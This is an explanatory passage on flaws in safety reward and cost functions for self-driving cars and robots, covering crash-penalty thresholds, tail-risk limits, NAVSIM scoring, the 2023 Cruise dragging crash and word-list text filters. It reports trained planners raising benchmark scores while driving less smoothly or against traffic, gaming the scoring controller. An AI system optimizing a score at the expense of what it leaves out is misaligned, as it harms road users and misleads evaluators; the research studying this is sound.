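Ranking the crash below the parked car is a low bar. A stricter check asks how often a car could crash before the reward function scored driving no better than staying parked. Let $G_{\text{succ}}$, $G_{\text{idle}}$ and $G_{\text{crash}}$ be the total rewards for a successful trip, a parked car and a trip that ends in a crash halfway. The *indifference point* is the success probability $p$ at which driving and parking have the same expected total:

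$$G_{\text{idle}} = p\,G_{\text{succ}} + (1-p)\,G_{\text{crash}}.$$

Rearranging gives the number of successful trips per crash,

$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{G_{\text{idle}} - G_{\text{crash}}}{G_{\text{succ}} - G_{\text{idle}}}.$$

For trips of length $L$, the distance driven per crash is then $\big(\tfrac{p}{1-p} + 0.5\big)L$, where the 0.5 is the half-trip that ended in the crash.

Suppose that a 10 km trip scores +10 if it succeeds, 0 if the car stays parked and −90 if it crashes. Driving and parking score equally on average when the probability of success, $p$, satisfies $p/(1-p) = 90/10 = 9$, so $p$ is 0.9. If crashes happen halfway through a trip on average, the car then drives 9.5 × 10 = 95 km per crash, and any car that crashes less often than that scores better by driving than by parking. To raise this threshold to 500,000 km, the designer must require about 50,000 successful trips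 per crash, and so set a crash score near −500,000, which few people would arrive at by intuition.

Knox and colleagues applied the formula to the two reward functions that had ranked the crash below the parked car. The stricter one deducts $1000 \times (v^2 + 0.5)$ points for hitting something at $v$ metres per second, or about 2,326 points at the trained car's average speed of 1.35 m/s. Because of the time penalty, a parked car ends the run with −120 points, while a successful trip scores −31. Each success is therefore worth 89 points more than parking, and about 25 successes offset one crash. Each trip covers only 40 metres, so a car that crashes once every 1.02 km scores as well as one that stays parked. (The paper's appendix prints the crash total as −515.71, but the penalty above gives about −2,342, and only that value leads to the published 1.02 km.) Under the other function, the equivalent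 rate is one crash every 0.11 km.

For comparison, Knox and colleagues estimated how often 16- and 17-year-old Americans crash when legally drunk. Even the strictest of the nine reward functions would score driving above parking for a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as those teenagers.

The comparison is somewhat biased against the reward functions. The human figures include only collisions reported to the police, and the two functions come from short tasks at junctions and bends, where each kilometre is probably more dangerous than average. One of the nine functions was for a racing game. These differences are unlikely to account for a factor of 2,000.

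Knox and colleagues also suggest a less arbitrary way to choose weights: express every outcome in money. The US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020, based on the value of reducing a small risk of death. If a 10 km trip is worth $10 to the passenger, a crash that kills one person should cancel the value of 1.16 million trips, or 11.6 million km of travel. Injuries, damage and fear would also need prices.

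### Large penalties and cars that will not move

The usual objection to a large crash penalty is that the agent, which crashes often early in training, will learn to stay still. With a crash score of −500,000, a car that crashes on half its trips averages about −250,000 if it drives and 0 if it stays parked, so training pushes it towards parking, where it gets no practice. Even the milder score of −90 has this effect on any car that crashes on more than a tenth of its trips.

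*DriveMind* (2025) includes a comparison with agents whose only reward was −1 for a collision, and these agents ended up driving at close to zero speed. This is weak evidence about the size of penalties because the agents got no reward for making progress. A baseline with a fuller reward is more relevant. It learned comfortable but often overly cautious driving, which the paper attributes to the baseline's large safety penalties.

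Knox and colleagues accept that the problem is real but reply that a lenient penalty is the wrong solution. The correct penalty for a crash doesn't depend on how well the car currently drives, even though that skill affects whether the penalty stops the car from moving. They suggest starting from a policy that can already drive reasonably well, or starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the car improves. Once the penalty reaches that value, the earlier reduction no longer affects which policy is best. They had not tested this, and they list it as work for others.

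### Driving rewards since 2025

More recently published rewards have a similar weakness. Jaeger and colleagues award 100 points for completing a route and deduct 1 point for a collision, which also ends the run. They kept the deduction small so that, early in training, the agent would not score worse by driving than by staying parked. Crashing halfway through the route scores 50 − 1 = 49, compared with 0 for staying parked.

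In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) trained cars among copies of themselves on a map of Tartu, Estonia. A car earns 0.25 points per waypoint, for up to eight waypoints in a run. The penalty for a crash is $C(1 + 0.1v)$, where $v$ is the car's speed in m/s and $C$ varies between 0 and 1 during training to produce a mix of careful and reckless drivers. When $C$ is 1, a car that crashes at 10 m/s loses 2 points, as much as it can earn from all eight waypoints.

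*Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) gives 100 points for reaching the goal and deducts 50 for a collision. *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) gives 25 for success and deducts 10 for hitting a vehicle or 15 for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist. The second paper uses safe reinforcement learning, so its reward may not be the only limit on the car's behavior.

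*Balancing Progress and Safety* (Abouelazm, Michel and colleagues, 2025) presents a reward written partly in response to Knox and colleagues. It removes the penalty for running out of time, so that waiting is not penalized more than crashing, and adds a penalty for risky positions before any contact. The car earns 25 or 50 points for success, depending on how well it lines up at the goal, and loses between 25 and 50 points for a collision, depending on speed.

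The table puts these rewards through the indifference formula, with a parked car at 0.

| Reward function | Successful trip | Crash | Success rate at which driving equals parking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jaeger and colleagues | 100 | 49 (halfway) | None, since even a crash beats parking |
| Sisask and colleagues | 2 | −1 (halfway, at 10 m/s) | 33% |
| *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* | 100 | −50 | 33% |
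| *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* | 25 | −15 (pedestrian or cyclist) | 38% |
| Abouelazm and colleagues | 50 | −50 (top speed) | 50% |

The last three rows include only the points for finishing and crashing. Adding points for progress along the way would make them more lenient. Five papers are too few for a survey, but under each of these rewards, a car that crashes on 49% of its trips would score at least as well as a parked car.

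A low crash penalty can still produce a safe driver. Sisask and colleagues modelled their reward terms on those of Gigaflow, an earlier system reported to have driven more than 3 million simulated kilometres between incidents. In every row of the table, a completed trip scores higher than a crash, so an agent that can learn to finish trips safely has a reason to do so under any of these penalties. The size of the penalty matters when the agent can't both finish the trip and drive safely, for example when a broken-down lorry blocks the only road and the right thing to do is wait.

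Cars trained on the reward by Abouelazm and colleagues still collided in 19.6% of test runs in light traffic and 38.8% in heavy traffic. Without the penalty for risky positions, they collided in 35.5% and 62.7%. Penalizing risk before a crash evidently made the cars collide much less often.

### What an average limit permits

With a multiplier that adjusts itself, the designer chooses a cost limit instead of a weight. The limit normally applies to the average total cost per run, so a system can stay within it and still cause rare disasters.

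A common limit is an average cost of 25 per run of 1,000 steps, with a cost of 1 for each unsafe step. A steady policy that is unsafe for 25 steps in every run meets this limit. An erratic policy that is safe in 97.5% of runs and unsafe at every step in the other 2.5% also meets it, since 0.025 × 1,000 = 25. The difference may not matter if the cost stands for brief contact with a cone, but if it stands for exposure to a toxic gas, the erratic policy could kill someone in one run out of 40.

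Finance has two standard measures for this kind of risk. Let $C$ be the total cost of a run and $\varepsilon$ a small share of runs, such as 5%. The *value at risk* is the lowest threshold that the cost exceeds in at most a share $\varepsilon$ of runs. The *conditional value at risk*, or CVaR, is the average cost within the worst share $\varepsilon$ of runs, which a program can compute as

$$\text{CVaR}_{\varepsilon} = \min_{\eta}\Big(\eta + \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,\, C - \eta)\big]\Big).$$

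For the steady policy, both measures equal 25 at any $\varepsilon$. At $\varepsilon = 5\%$, the erratic policy has a value at risk of 0, because only 2.5% of its runs have any cost, so it looks safer than the steady policy by that measure. Its CVaR is 500, because half of the worst 5% of runs cost 1,000 and the other half cost nothing. The erratic policy would therefore fail a limit of 25 on CVaR.

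Limits on the tail are hard to train with, because few runs carry any information about it. At a threshold of 2%, a batch of 100 runs contains about two that matter. Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization*, avoid this by using the mean and variance of the cost, which every run helps to estimate. Their method, Canary, aims to keep the probability that a run's cost exceeds a limit $\ell$ below $\varepsilon$. It relies on Cantelli's inequality, which holds for any distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$:

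$$P(C - \mu \ge \lambda) \le \frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2 + \lambda^2} \quad \text{for any } \lambda > 0.$$

Setting $\lambda = \ell - \mu$ and requiring the right-hand side to be at most $\varepsilon$ gives

$$\Big(\frac{1}{\varepsilon} - 1\Big)\sigma^2 \le (\ell - \mu)^2.$$

At $\varepsilon = 0.02$ the factor in brackets is 49, so the average cost must be at least seven standard deviations below the limit. The erratic policy has a standard deviation of about 156, so its average cost would need to be nearly 1,100 below the limit. With the limit at 100, it is 75 below.

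Tangri and Calliess tested Canary on three simulated tasks with a 2% threshold, training 30 agents on each. Averaged over the second half of training, all 30 agents stayed within the threshold in a task that limits a walking robot's energy use, and 26 of 30 did in each of the other two tasks, navigating around hazards and crossing an icy grid. With a rival method that limits conditional value at risk (CVaR), no agents stayed within the threshold in the walking task, 26 did in the navigation task, and 16 did on the icy grid.

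Canary's agents gave up much of their reward for safety. In the navigation task, they earned an average reward of 4.0, compared with 6.4 for the CVaR method and 69.0 for an agent with no constraint. Seven standard deviations is a worst-case margin, and most cost distributions need less. But assuming a bell curve to get a smaller margin would have been a bad mistake here, because in two of the tasks a bell curve with the same mean and variance would have understated the chance of exceeding the limit by factors of about 30,000 and 2 million.

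### Runs that end early

A run's total cost also depends on how long the run lasts. If a robot's fall ends the run, the fall also stops the cost from accumulating. In the extreme case, the only cost is 1 for a crash, and a crash ends the run. The total can then never exceed 1, so the robot can crash in every run and stay within a limit of 25.

Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024), in *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, found a less extreme version in a task where a one-legged robot hops forward under a speed limit and a run can end early. Early in training, one method appeared safer than another because its average cost was lower, but its runs were also much shorter, and the paper calls the low cost "deceptively low".

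Eckel and colleagues instead measure how long the agent stays in an unsafe condition without a break. For each run, they divide the longest series of consecutive steps with a cost by the length of the run. They then take the highest value in each batch of runs and average these values over batches. To focus on the worst behaviour, they average only the worst tenth of batches.

The new metric divides the longest unbroken run of steps over the speed limit by the total number of steps completed. Suppose a robot falls after 20 steps, having spent the last 17 over the speed limit. Its total cost is 17, under the limit of 25, but its score on the new metric is 17/20 = 0.85. Another robot completes 1,000 steps and is over the speed limit for 100 of them, in bursts of at most 3 steps. Its total cost is 100, but its score is 3/1,000 = 0.003. In the hopping task, the method with the deceptively low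 cost scored 0.85 in the first third of training and the other method scored 0.76, so the new metric reversed their ranking.

The metric can also understate harm. In a task where agents should walk around a forbidden circle, agents trained with one method learned to cut straight through it. They spent about 9 of 50 steps inside, above the cost limit of 5, but late in training they had the lowest scores of any method because the crossing was quick. Eckel and colleagues therefore recommend reading the metric alongside the average cost. The metric also measures only duration, so a violent collision that lasts one step barely affects the score for a long run.

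### A better training signal can be a worse measure

Setting the limit to zero does not reliably avoid these problems, because training may not meet it. A cost that is never negative can average zero only if no run has any violation. In *AutoCost*, He, Zhao and Liu (2023) found that two standard methods, Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) and a Lagrangian method, kept violating a zero limit in Safety Gym even after training had settled. Both methods brought the average cost down to 0.5 when that was the limit, but neither reached 0 under the zero limit.

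The first test used a cost limit of −1, which is impossible to meet. CPO ignored the reward and concentrated on reducing cost, so it reached zero violations but did the task much worse. The Lagrangian method behaved about the same as before.

They then changed the cost. The original one gives no signal until the robot is already in a hazard, so He and colleagues tried charging for every step that brings the robot closer to the nearest hazard:

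$$c_t = \max(0,\; d_{t-1} - d_t),$$

where $d_t$ is the distance to that hazard. CPO quickly reached zero violations, again with a large loss of reward. The Lagrangian method came close to zero and still did the task well. A cost that suits one training algorithm can therefore be a poor choice for another.

AutoCost automatically searches for an extra cost to add to the original one. A neural network with just 41 parameters computes this extra cost from the robot's hazard sensor readings. The search starts with 50 random networks and trains agents with each. It keeps the tenth of the networks whose agents violate the original cost least often, changes them randomly and repeats the process. If more than a tenth produce agents with no violations, it keeps those whose agents earn the highest reward.

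He and colleagues ran the search on one task, then tested the network it selected on others. With a simple robot, both the Lagrangian method and CPO reached zero violations on that task and on three new combinations of task and obstacle, with some loss of reward. Both also succeeded with a wheeled robot. With a four-legged robot, only the Lagrangian method succeeded, because CPO never learned the task.

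A map of the extra cost shows high values around each hazard, where the robot has done no harm yet. A wider safety margin set by hand also brought violations to zero, but the robot earned much less reward.

The combined cost never fell to its limit of zero, even though the robots had stopped entering hazards. Anyone judging the agents by their training cost would have thought them still unsafe. The extra cost produces many false positives as a measure of harm, since it penalises robots for being near hazards, but it works better than the accurate cost for training because it penalises the agent before the harm happens. Knox and colleagues make the same distinction between measurement and training for rewards, and recommend that designers write the true function and any training aids separately and report results for both.

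AutoCost can only find better ways to prevent harms that the original cost counts, because its search judged every candidate by violations of that cost. A candidate whose robots always broke the vase that Safety Gym's cost ignores would rank as high as one whose robots never touched it.

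## Rules that ignore context in driving and robotics

Driving onto the pavement is normally dangerous, but it can be right when an ambulance is stuck behind the car. A cost function that only checks for wheels over the kerb gives the same penalty in both cases. No weight fixes this, because a penalty heavy enough to keep cars away from pedestrians also discourages making way for the ambulance.

The harm an event causes depends on the situation, but a rule that ignores context assigns the event the same cost every time. Suppose that crossing a lane line is dangerous nine times out of ten, and sensible the tenth time because a broken-down van blocks the lane. A cost of 1 per crossing wrongly penalizes the sensible crossing, while a cost of 0 misses the nine dangerous ones. The rule can score all ten correctly only if it also takes the van into account, and a real road would need further inputs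 for cyclists, roadworks, fallen branches and police officers waving cars through.

### How NAVSIM scores a drive

NAVSIM, a benchmark for self-driving software, uses recordings of real traffic. The software plans the car's next four seconds, and a simulator then drives the car along the plan while the other road users repeat their recorded movements. The result is a grade between 0 and 1, the Predictive Driver Model Score (PDMS). Zhu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *When the Score Becomes the Target*, give the formula as

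$$\text{PDMS} = \text{NC}\cdot\text{DAC}\cdot\frac{5\,\text{TTC} + 5\,\text{EP} + 2\,\text{C}}{12}.$$

| Term | Meaning | Values |
|---|---|---|
| NC | No at-fault collision | 1 if there is none, 0.5 for hitting a static object, 0 for other at-fault collisions |
| DAC | Drivable area compliance | 1 if the car stays on the drivable area, otherwise 0 |
| TTC | Time to collision | 1 if the car never comes too close to a collision, otherwise 0 |
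| EP | Ego progress | The car's progress along its route as a share of what a reference planner achieves, from 0 to 1 |
| C | Comfort | 1 if the car's motion stays within fixed limits, otherwise 0 |

A higher PDMS is better, so 1 − PDMS acts as a cost. NC (no at-fault collisions) and DAC (drivable area compliance) multiply everything else, so a zero in either one makes the whole score zero. A car therefore can't make up for a crash with progress, as it could under many driving rewards that add up points. But the score is also zero when a car has a good reason to leave the road.

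Suppose an ambulance comes up behind a car on an otherwise clear road. If the car mounts the kerb to let it pass, drivable area compliance (DAC) is 0, which makes the whole score 0. If the car stops gently in its lane and blocks the ambulance, every term is 1 except ego progress (EP), which is 0, and the score is (5 + 0 + 2)/12 = 7/12, or about 0.58. If the car drives on as though the ambulance weren't there, it can score 1. Making way gets the lowest score because no term measures the ambulance's delay.

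A car that blocks the ambulance in a traffic jam can also earn a perfect score. When neither the car nor the reference planner can advance more than 5 metres, the benchmark sets the progress score (EP) to 1 for any car with nonzero scores for avoiding at-fault collisions (NC) and staying in the drivable area (DAC). This exception is sensible for a car that has nowhere to go, but it also applies to a car that could make room for somebody else.

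### Excusing what the human driver did

*Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2025) introduced NAVSIM v2, which has a more general exception. If the human driver in the recording broke a rule, the benchmark does not penalise a car for breaking the same rule in that scene. Cao and colleagues wanted to stop penalising cars for labelling errors and for valid manoeuvres, such as briefly entering the opposite lane to get around an obstacle.

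The new version also adds rules. Its Extended Predictive Driver Model Score, or EPDMS, is

$$\text{EPDMS} = f_{\text{NC}}\, f_{\text{DAC}}\, f_{\text{DDC}}\, f_{\text{TLC}} \cdot \frac{5 f_{\text{TTC}} + 5 f_{\text{EP}} + 2 f_{\text{LK}} + 2 f_{\text{HC}} + 2 f_{\text{EC}}}{16}.$$

Each $f_m$ is 1 if the human broke rule $m$ in the same scene, and otherwise the car's score on that rule. DDC measures driving in the correct direction, TLC obeying traffic lights, and LK keeping to the lane. HC measures comfort given the car's preceding motion, and EC measures whether successive plans agree well enough for a smooth ride.

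If the recorded driver mounted the kerb for the ambulance, a car that does the same no longer scores zero. But the filter only cancels penalties, so a car that stays put and blocks the ambulance loses no points for not doing what the driver did. The two cars get the same score if they make equal progress and drive equally smoothly.

The filter also excuses real mistakes. *DriveCritic* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2025) scored the human drivers in NAVSIM's recordings against the benchmark's rules. On the standard test scenes, the humans averaged 0.97 for traffic lights and 0.87 for lane keeping. Each scene scores either 0 or 1 on each of these rules, so the humans were marked as breaking the traffic light rule in about 3% of scenes and the lane rule in about 13%. Some of these violations will be labelling errors or sensible manoeuvres. But if a human really ran a red light, every planner can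 run it in that scene without losing a point.

The filter also doesn't account for the size of a violation. If the human driver clipped the edge of the pavement with one wheel, the filter sets DAC to 1 even for a planner that drives along the pavement for the full four seconds. The planner is then not penalised for driving where people walk, though it would still lose its score if it hit someone.

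The filter also needs a recording of a human in the same situation, which a car on a real road doesn't have. NAVSIM v2 tests each planner first on a real scene and then on computer-generated views from nearby positions, up to 2 metres to either side of the human's path. The human never drove from most of those positions, so what was reasonable for the human may not be reasonable there.

Cao and colleagues acknowledge that human driving "is not always a gold standard for safety" and that the filter may hide important failures. Across 83 planners, the benchmark's scores explained about 80% of the variation in scores from a longer, interactive simulation, compared with 70% for the best single-stage test. But the simulation's scores also come from written rules, and the comparison left out traffic lights, lane keeping and extended comfort. The comparison shows that the benchmark can approximate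 the simulation's scores with less computation, and Cao and colleagues make no claim about performance on real roads.

### Where the score and a human judge disagree

Song and colleagues looked for scenes where the extended score would rank two plans differently from a person. They started with recordings in which the human driver had scored poorly on lane keeping or progress, and paired each driver's path with an alternative from a large set of possible paths. One of the researchers, who had more than five years of experience in autonomous driving research, then chose the better path in each of 1,166 test pairs.

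In 663 pairs, one path left its lane and made more progress than the other, which stayed in its lane. The annotator preferred the human's path in 92% of these pairs. In one example, the human moves slightly to the left to leave more space at the side, but a path that stays in the lane and makes unnecessarily little progress scores higher.

A car fails the lane-keeping rule if it is more than 0.5 metres from the lane centre for more than 2 seconds, whatever the reason. Failing lowers the score by 2/16, while a progress gap of $g$ lowers it by $5g/16$. If everything else is equal, the car that stays in its lane scores higher whenever $g$ is below 0.4. It can therefore wait behind an obstacle, lose over a third of the achievable progress, and still outscore a car that steers around the obstacle.

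In the other 503 pairs, the paths differed only in progress, and the human's path was slower. The faster path always scores higher in such a pair, but the annotator preferred the slower one 60% of the time. Slowing down may be a courtesy to another driver or a needless delay, and a measure of distance doesn't distinguish the two.

Overall, the score agreed with the annotator on 41.4% of the pairs, which is worse than chance. Song and colleagues deliberately chose scenes where they expected the score to fail, so this result doesn't show that it is wrong in most traffic. Their version of the formula also leaves out the human filter. The filter would excuse the human's lane violation in many of the 663 pairs, and the human's faster path would then win. It would not change the result in pairs where the human drove cautiously and broke no rule.

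Song and colleagues also trained their own judge, a vision-language model called DriveCritic. It receives camera views, a map with the two paths drawn on it, the car's speed and acceleration, and the scores for lane keeping and progress. It then reasons in writing and picks a path.

| Judge | Agreement with the annotator |
|---|---|
| Extended score (EPDMS) | 41.4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the model behind DriveCritic, before training | 48.0% |
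| OpenAI o3 | 53.3% |
| GPT-5 | 55.2% |
| An image classifier trained on the same task | 64.8% |
| DriveCritic | 76.0% |

DriveCritic's result looks less impressive given that a judge could score 78% by recognising the human's path and always choosing it. The annotator preferred that path in 912 of the 1,166 pairs. The training data encouraged this approach, because Song and colleagues labelled the human's path as better in every training pair that traded lane keeping against progress. DriveCritic may therefore have learned partly to recognise human driving rather than to judge when it is right to leave a lane. It also changed its answer in 18% of pairs when the researchers swapped the order of the two paths.

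A single annotator's choices can't show how often other experienced drivers would have chosen differently. The large gap in the lane-keeping pairs probably reflects a real fault in the rule, but the 60–40 split over progress could easily shift with another annotator.

### Planners trained on the score

Many developers now train planners to raise the benchmark score, and Zhu and colleagues studied what else changes when they do.

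The original PDMS score gives no weight to driving in the correct direction. In a first test of this omission, researchers shifted ordinary paths sideways into lanes where traffic runs the other way, keeping the speeds the same. They used only pairs in which both the original and the shifted path stayed on the road and avoided collisions. In 42 such pairs, the wrong-way car drove an average of 8.8 metres against traffic, and the mean difference in score between the two paths was 0.00002.

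Zhu and colleagues then compared planners trained to imitate human drivers with versions that had gone through reinforcement learning, using rewards based on PDMS or closely related to it. The table shows four comparisons, with the imitation-trained version first. Heading jitter adds up the changes in how sharply a planned path turns, so it is zero for a straight line or a steady bend and high for a wobbly path.

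| Planner | PDMS | Correct direction | Lane keeping | Heading jitter (radians) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReCogDrive-2B | 0.863 → 0.905 | 0.980 → 0.967 | 0.860 → 0.802 | 0.50 → 1.69 |
| DiffusionDrive | 0.881 → 0.909 | 0.981 → 0.968 | 0.860 → 0.840 | 0.62 → 1.99 |
| Qwen-Drive | 0.879 → 0.905 | 0.987 → 0.985 | 0.863 → 0.851 | 0.48 → 0.55 |
| NoRD | 0.738 → 0.846 | 0.946 → 0.963 | 0.813 → 0.827 | 0.99 → 0.78 |

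All four planners' scores rose. In the first two, direction, lane keeping and smoothness got worse, while Qwen-Drive changed much less. NoRD improved on every measure in the table. It started from a much lower score, so it had more ordinary mistakes to correct, and it chooses from a fixed set of paths based on human driving. Training on an incomplete score therefore doesn't always damage what the score leaves out, but the score does nothing to prevent that damage.

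The wobbling shows that a score can miss a property even when one of its terms is meant to measure it. PDMS measures comfort only after a simulated controller has turned the plan into motion, and the controller smooths out much of the wobble. The comfort term is also pass or fail, and plans failed it in 0.14% of evaluations. When Zhu and colleagues smoothed DiffusionDrive's plans, they removed 70% to 74% of the jitter, but the average score changed by less than 0.01. In one scene, a visibly wobbly plan scored 0.979, while the human driver scored 0.878.

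This might not matter if the controller always corrected the plans. To find out, Zhu and colleagues ran planners through 288 difficult scenes, with a new plan every half second. They compared runs in which the usual controller followed each plan with runs in which the simulator moved the car exactly as planned.

| Planner | PDMS with the controller | PDMS with exact playback |
|---|---|---|
| ReCogDrive-2B | 0.580 → 0.798 | 0.688 → 0.452 |
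| ReCogDrive-8B | 0.628 → 0.786 | 0.690 → 0.490 |
| Qwen-Drive | 0.697 → 0.834 | 0.787 → 0.398 |
| NoRD | 0.462 → 0.648 | 0.516 → 0.672 |

Reinforcement learning made three of the planners better when they were tested with the controller and worse when they were tested without it. For Qwen-Drive, it reduced the number of scenes in which the car left the road from 66 to 27 with the controller, but raised it from 26 to 111 under playback. Its plans usually included slowing down, but each new plan set a higher speed than the one before, so the car kept going too fast. Part of the planners' improvement therefore depended on the controller, which the score treats as fixed. The experiment doesn't show that the trained planners would be worse on a road, because a real car also has a controller, though a different one.

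The extended score reflects some of these problems. On the official two-stage test, the two versions of ReCogDrive and Qwen-Drive showed no clear overall gain from reinforcement learning, and their extended comfort scores fell sharply. ReCogDrive-2B's score fell from 0.764 to 0.329 on the real scenes. NoRD still showed a gain. The two-stage test uses harder scenes as well as more rules, so the added rules may not account for the whole difference.

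Developers have since built the extended score into planners. *Code WAM* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a planner that predicts the consequences of many candidate plans and combines them in a formula modelled on EPDMS, which multiplies the safety terms and averages the rest. The planner reaches a PDMS of 93.6 out of 100. With this design, a rule that gives the wrong result in an unusual situation affects the path the car takes as well as the planner's place on a leaderboard.

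### The Cruise crash of 2 October 2023

A rule that ignores context can cause severe harm without any training or optimisation. On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human-driven Nissan hit a woman who was crossing against the signal and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The taxi hit her at 18.6 mph, ran over her and stopped. It then set off again and dragged her about 20 feet.

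According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), the car's software had a subsystem that detected collisions and selected a response. In many cases the car would pull over out of traffic, and in others it would stay where it was, depending on who or what else was involved, where the impact was and how severe it seemed.

Pulling over is often right, for example after a scrape along the side of the car, because a vehicle that stays in a traffic lane may cause another crash or block an ambulance. But if a person is underneath, moving is about the worst thing the car can do. The rule was supposed to distinguish these situations partly by where the car had been hit.

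In a report that Cruise (2024) filed with a California regulator, the engineering firm Exponent reconstructed what went wrong. As the woman fell, the car tracked her only intermittently. Just before the impact, the laser sensors that the collision system relied on could detect only her raised leg, which was bent out towards the next lane. The system therefore located her at the side of the car instead of in front of it, and registered a side impact. The prescribed response to a side impact was to move to the outermost lane and stop there, while a frontal impact called for an emergency stop.

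The car was already in the outermost lane, so even the wrong response should have left it where it was. But its map mislabelled the edge of that lane, and the software did not classify the position as a place to stop. The car moved off after being stationary for less than a tenth of a second. It reached 7.7 mph before a separate safety response stopped it, triggered by a mismatch in wheel speeds that the woman's body had caused.

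The collision system treated everything except motor vehicles and other large objects as a vulnerable road user, so it did not need to recognise the woman as a pedestrian. The designers had allowed for mistakes about what the car had hit, but not about where the impact had occurred.

Engineers had fixed the response in advance, and the car carried it out after its perception system misclassified the collision. No trained agent was exploiting a cost function, and Exponent found no evidence that a hardware or software fault caused the crash. The rule had the same weakness as the driving scores, in that it reduced a complicated situation to a few features, and a mistake in one of them made a normally sensible manoeuvre harmful.

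Exponent also observed that an alert human driver would have noticed an impact of some kind and would not have driven on without investigating. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, argues that the software should have waited as well. Remote assistants connected to the car within about five seconds of the impact, but by then it was already dragging the pedestrian. Koopman accepts that clearing the road quickly is desirable, but thinks the situation after a collision is too uncertain for a car to move without a brief check by a person. He suggests that earlier criticism of stranded robotaxis for blocking traffic may have pushed the designers towards moving quickly.

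A car that stops and waits in a live lane after every minor bump is also a hazard. But an unnecessary wait of half a minute usually just delays traffic, while an unnecessary movement can kill someone under the car. This is a reason to wait when the software can't tell whether anyone is there.

Road testing was unlikely to expose the problem. Cruise estimated that a collision with a risk of serious injury from this defect could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its cars had driven a little over 5 million miles, so the expected number of such collisions was between 0.05 and 0.5. Cruise recalled the software on 950 vehicles and changed it so that the car would have stayed still in the same circumstances. The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, closed its investigation in January 2025, and its *ODI Resume* (2025) records that Cruise had ceased operations by then. The regulator examined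 1,113 reports of conflicts with pedestrians, but only five were collisions, so there was little real experience for checking how a car should behave after hitting someone.

### Robots whose harms are not collisions

Most of the rules so far concern where a vehicle is and what it touches, but a kitchen robot can do harm without hitting anything, for example by spilling soup on a socket or leaving a cloth on a hot stove. Suppose its cost function adds 1 whenever the robot comes within 30 centimetres of a person. The robot then gets the same penalty for handing someone a glass of water as for jabbing a knife towards them at the same distance, and no penalty for pointing the knife at their face from 40 centimetres away.

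The missing information is what the objects are and what they can do. Researchers call safety that depends on this information *semantic safety*. Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) introduced ASIMOV, a set of tests for it, in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*. They used hospital injury reports and images of real scenes to generate undesirable situations, then tested whether the models that control robots could recognise what was wrong. They also had models write and amend "constitutions", lists of plain-language rules for a robot. With the best generated constitution, the models' judgements matched people's 84.3% of the time, more often than with a human-written constitution or none.

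Written rules can therefore still help when a model interprets them in light of the scene. But an 84.3% agreement rate means nearly one judgement in six is wrong, and a model that answers correctly about a picture may still fail to stop a moving arm in time. A follow-up, *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (2025), adds videos in which a safe situation becomes unsafe, to test whether models recognise when to step in.

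Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, work on the movement itself. Their robot learns a *world model*, a neural network that compresses camera images into a short list of numbers, the latent state $z$, and predicts how an action will change it. Instead of writing a formula for a spill, people label examples of failure, and a classifier learns a safety margin $\ell(z)$ that is positive in safe states and negative in failed ones. The quantity that matters is then

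$$V(z) = \max_{\pi}\,\min_{t \ge 0}\; \ell(z_t),$$

where $z_t$ is the state after $t$ steps, starting from $z$. This is the smallest margin the robot will ever have if it does its best to stay safe from now on. If $V(z)$ is negative, a failure is coming whatever the robot does, even if nothing has spilled yet.

A filter uses this value to check each action before the robot takes it. If the value of the predicted next state is well above zero, the robot goes ahead with its task. Otherwise, the filter substitutes the action that keeps the value highest. In tests on a real robot arm, the method prevented the arm from spilling the contents of a bag, whether a trained policy or a person was controlling it.

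The classifier judges the whole scene, so it can treat the same movement differently depending on whether the bag is open. But it can only use what the camera shows. *What You Don't Know Can Hurt You* (Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) tested the approach on overheating, which an ordinary camera may not reveal. With colour images alone, the filter could learn to avoid seeing the failure instead of preventing it. When other sensor data was added during training, the latent state included information about temperature, and a robot arm using only its ordinary camera then kept a pot of wax from overheating.

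## Filtering text by words and scores

A programmer who asks how to kill a process wants to stop a program from running. A filter that blocks every message containing "kill" would block this question and let through "I know where your daughter goes to school". The filter's cost function only checks for a word, but the harm depends on what the message means and who receives it. Developers later turned to learned scores and then trained language models to refuse harmful requests, but these methods also miss some harms and block harmless text.

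### Word lists

The Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, or C4, is a huge collection of English web pages for training language models. Its filter removed every page that contained any word from a public list of "bad" words. The list began as a way to keep such words out of a search engine's autocomplete suggestions. A false alarm there does almost no harm because the user gets a different suggestion, but in C4 it removes a whole page.

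In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) sorted 100,000 of the pages the list had removed into 50 groups by topic. Only 16 groups, containing 31% of the pages, were largely sexual, while others covered science, medicine, law and politics. The list was especially likely to remove pages that mentioned a sexual orientation. The researchers read some of the removed pages and found that 36% of those mentioning "gay" and 22% of those mentioning "lesbian" were inoffensive or non-sexual.

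The list removed 42% of pages in African American English and 32% of pages in Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2% of pages in White-aligned English. A statistical model trained on tweets assigned the dialects. If that model treats some of the listed words as signs of a dialect, the true gap is smaller. African American English made up 0.07% of the pages in C4 after filtering. The removal rate implies a share of roughly 0.11% before filtering, so it was already scarce.

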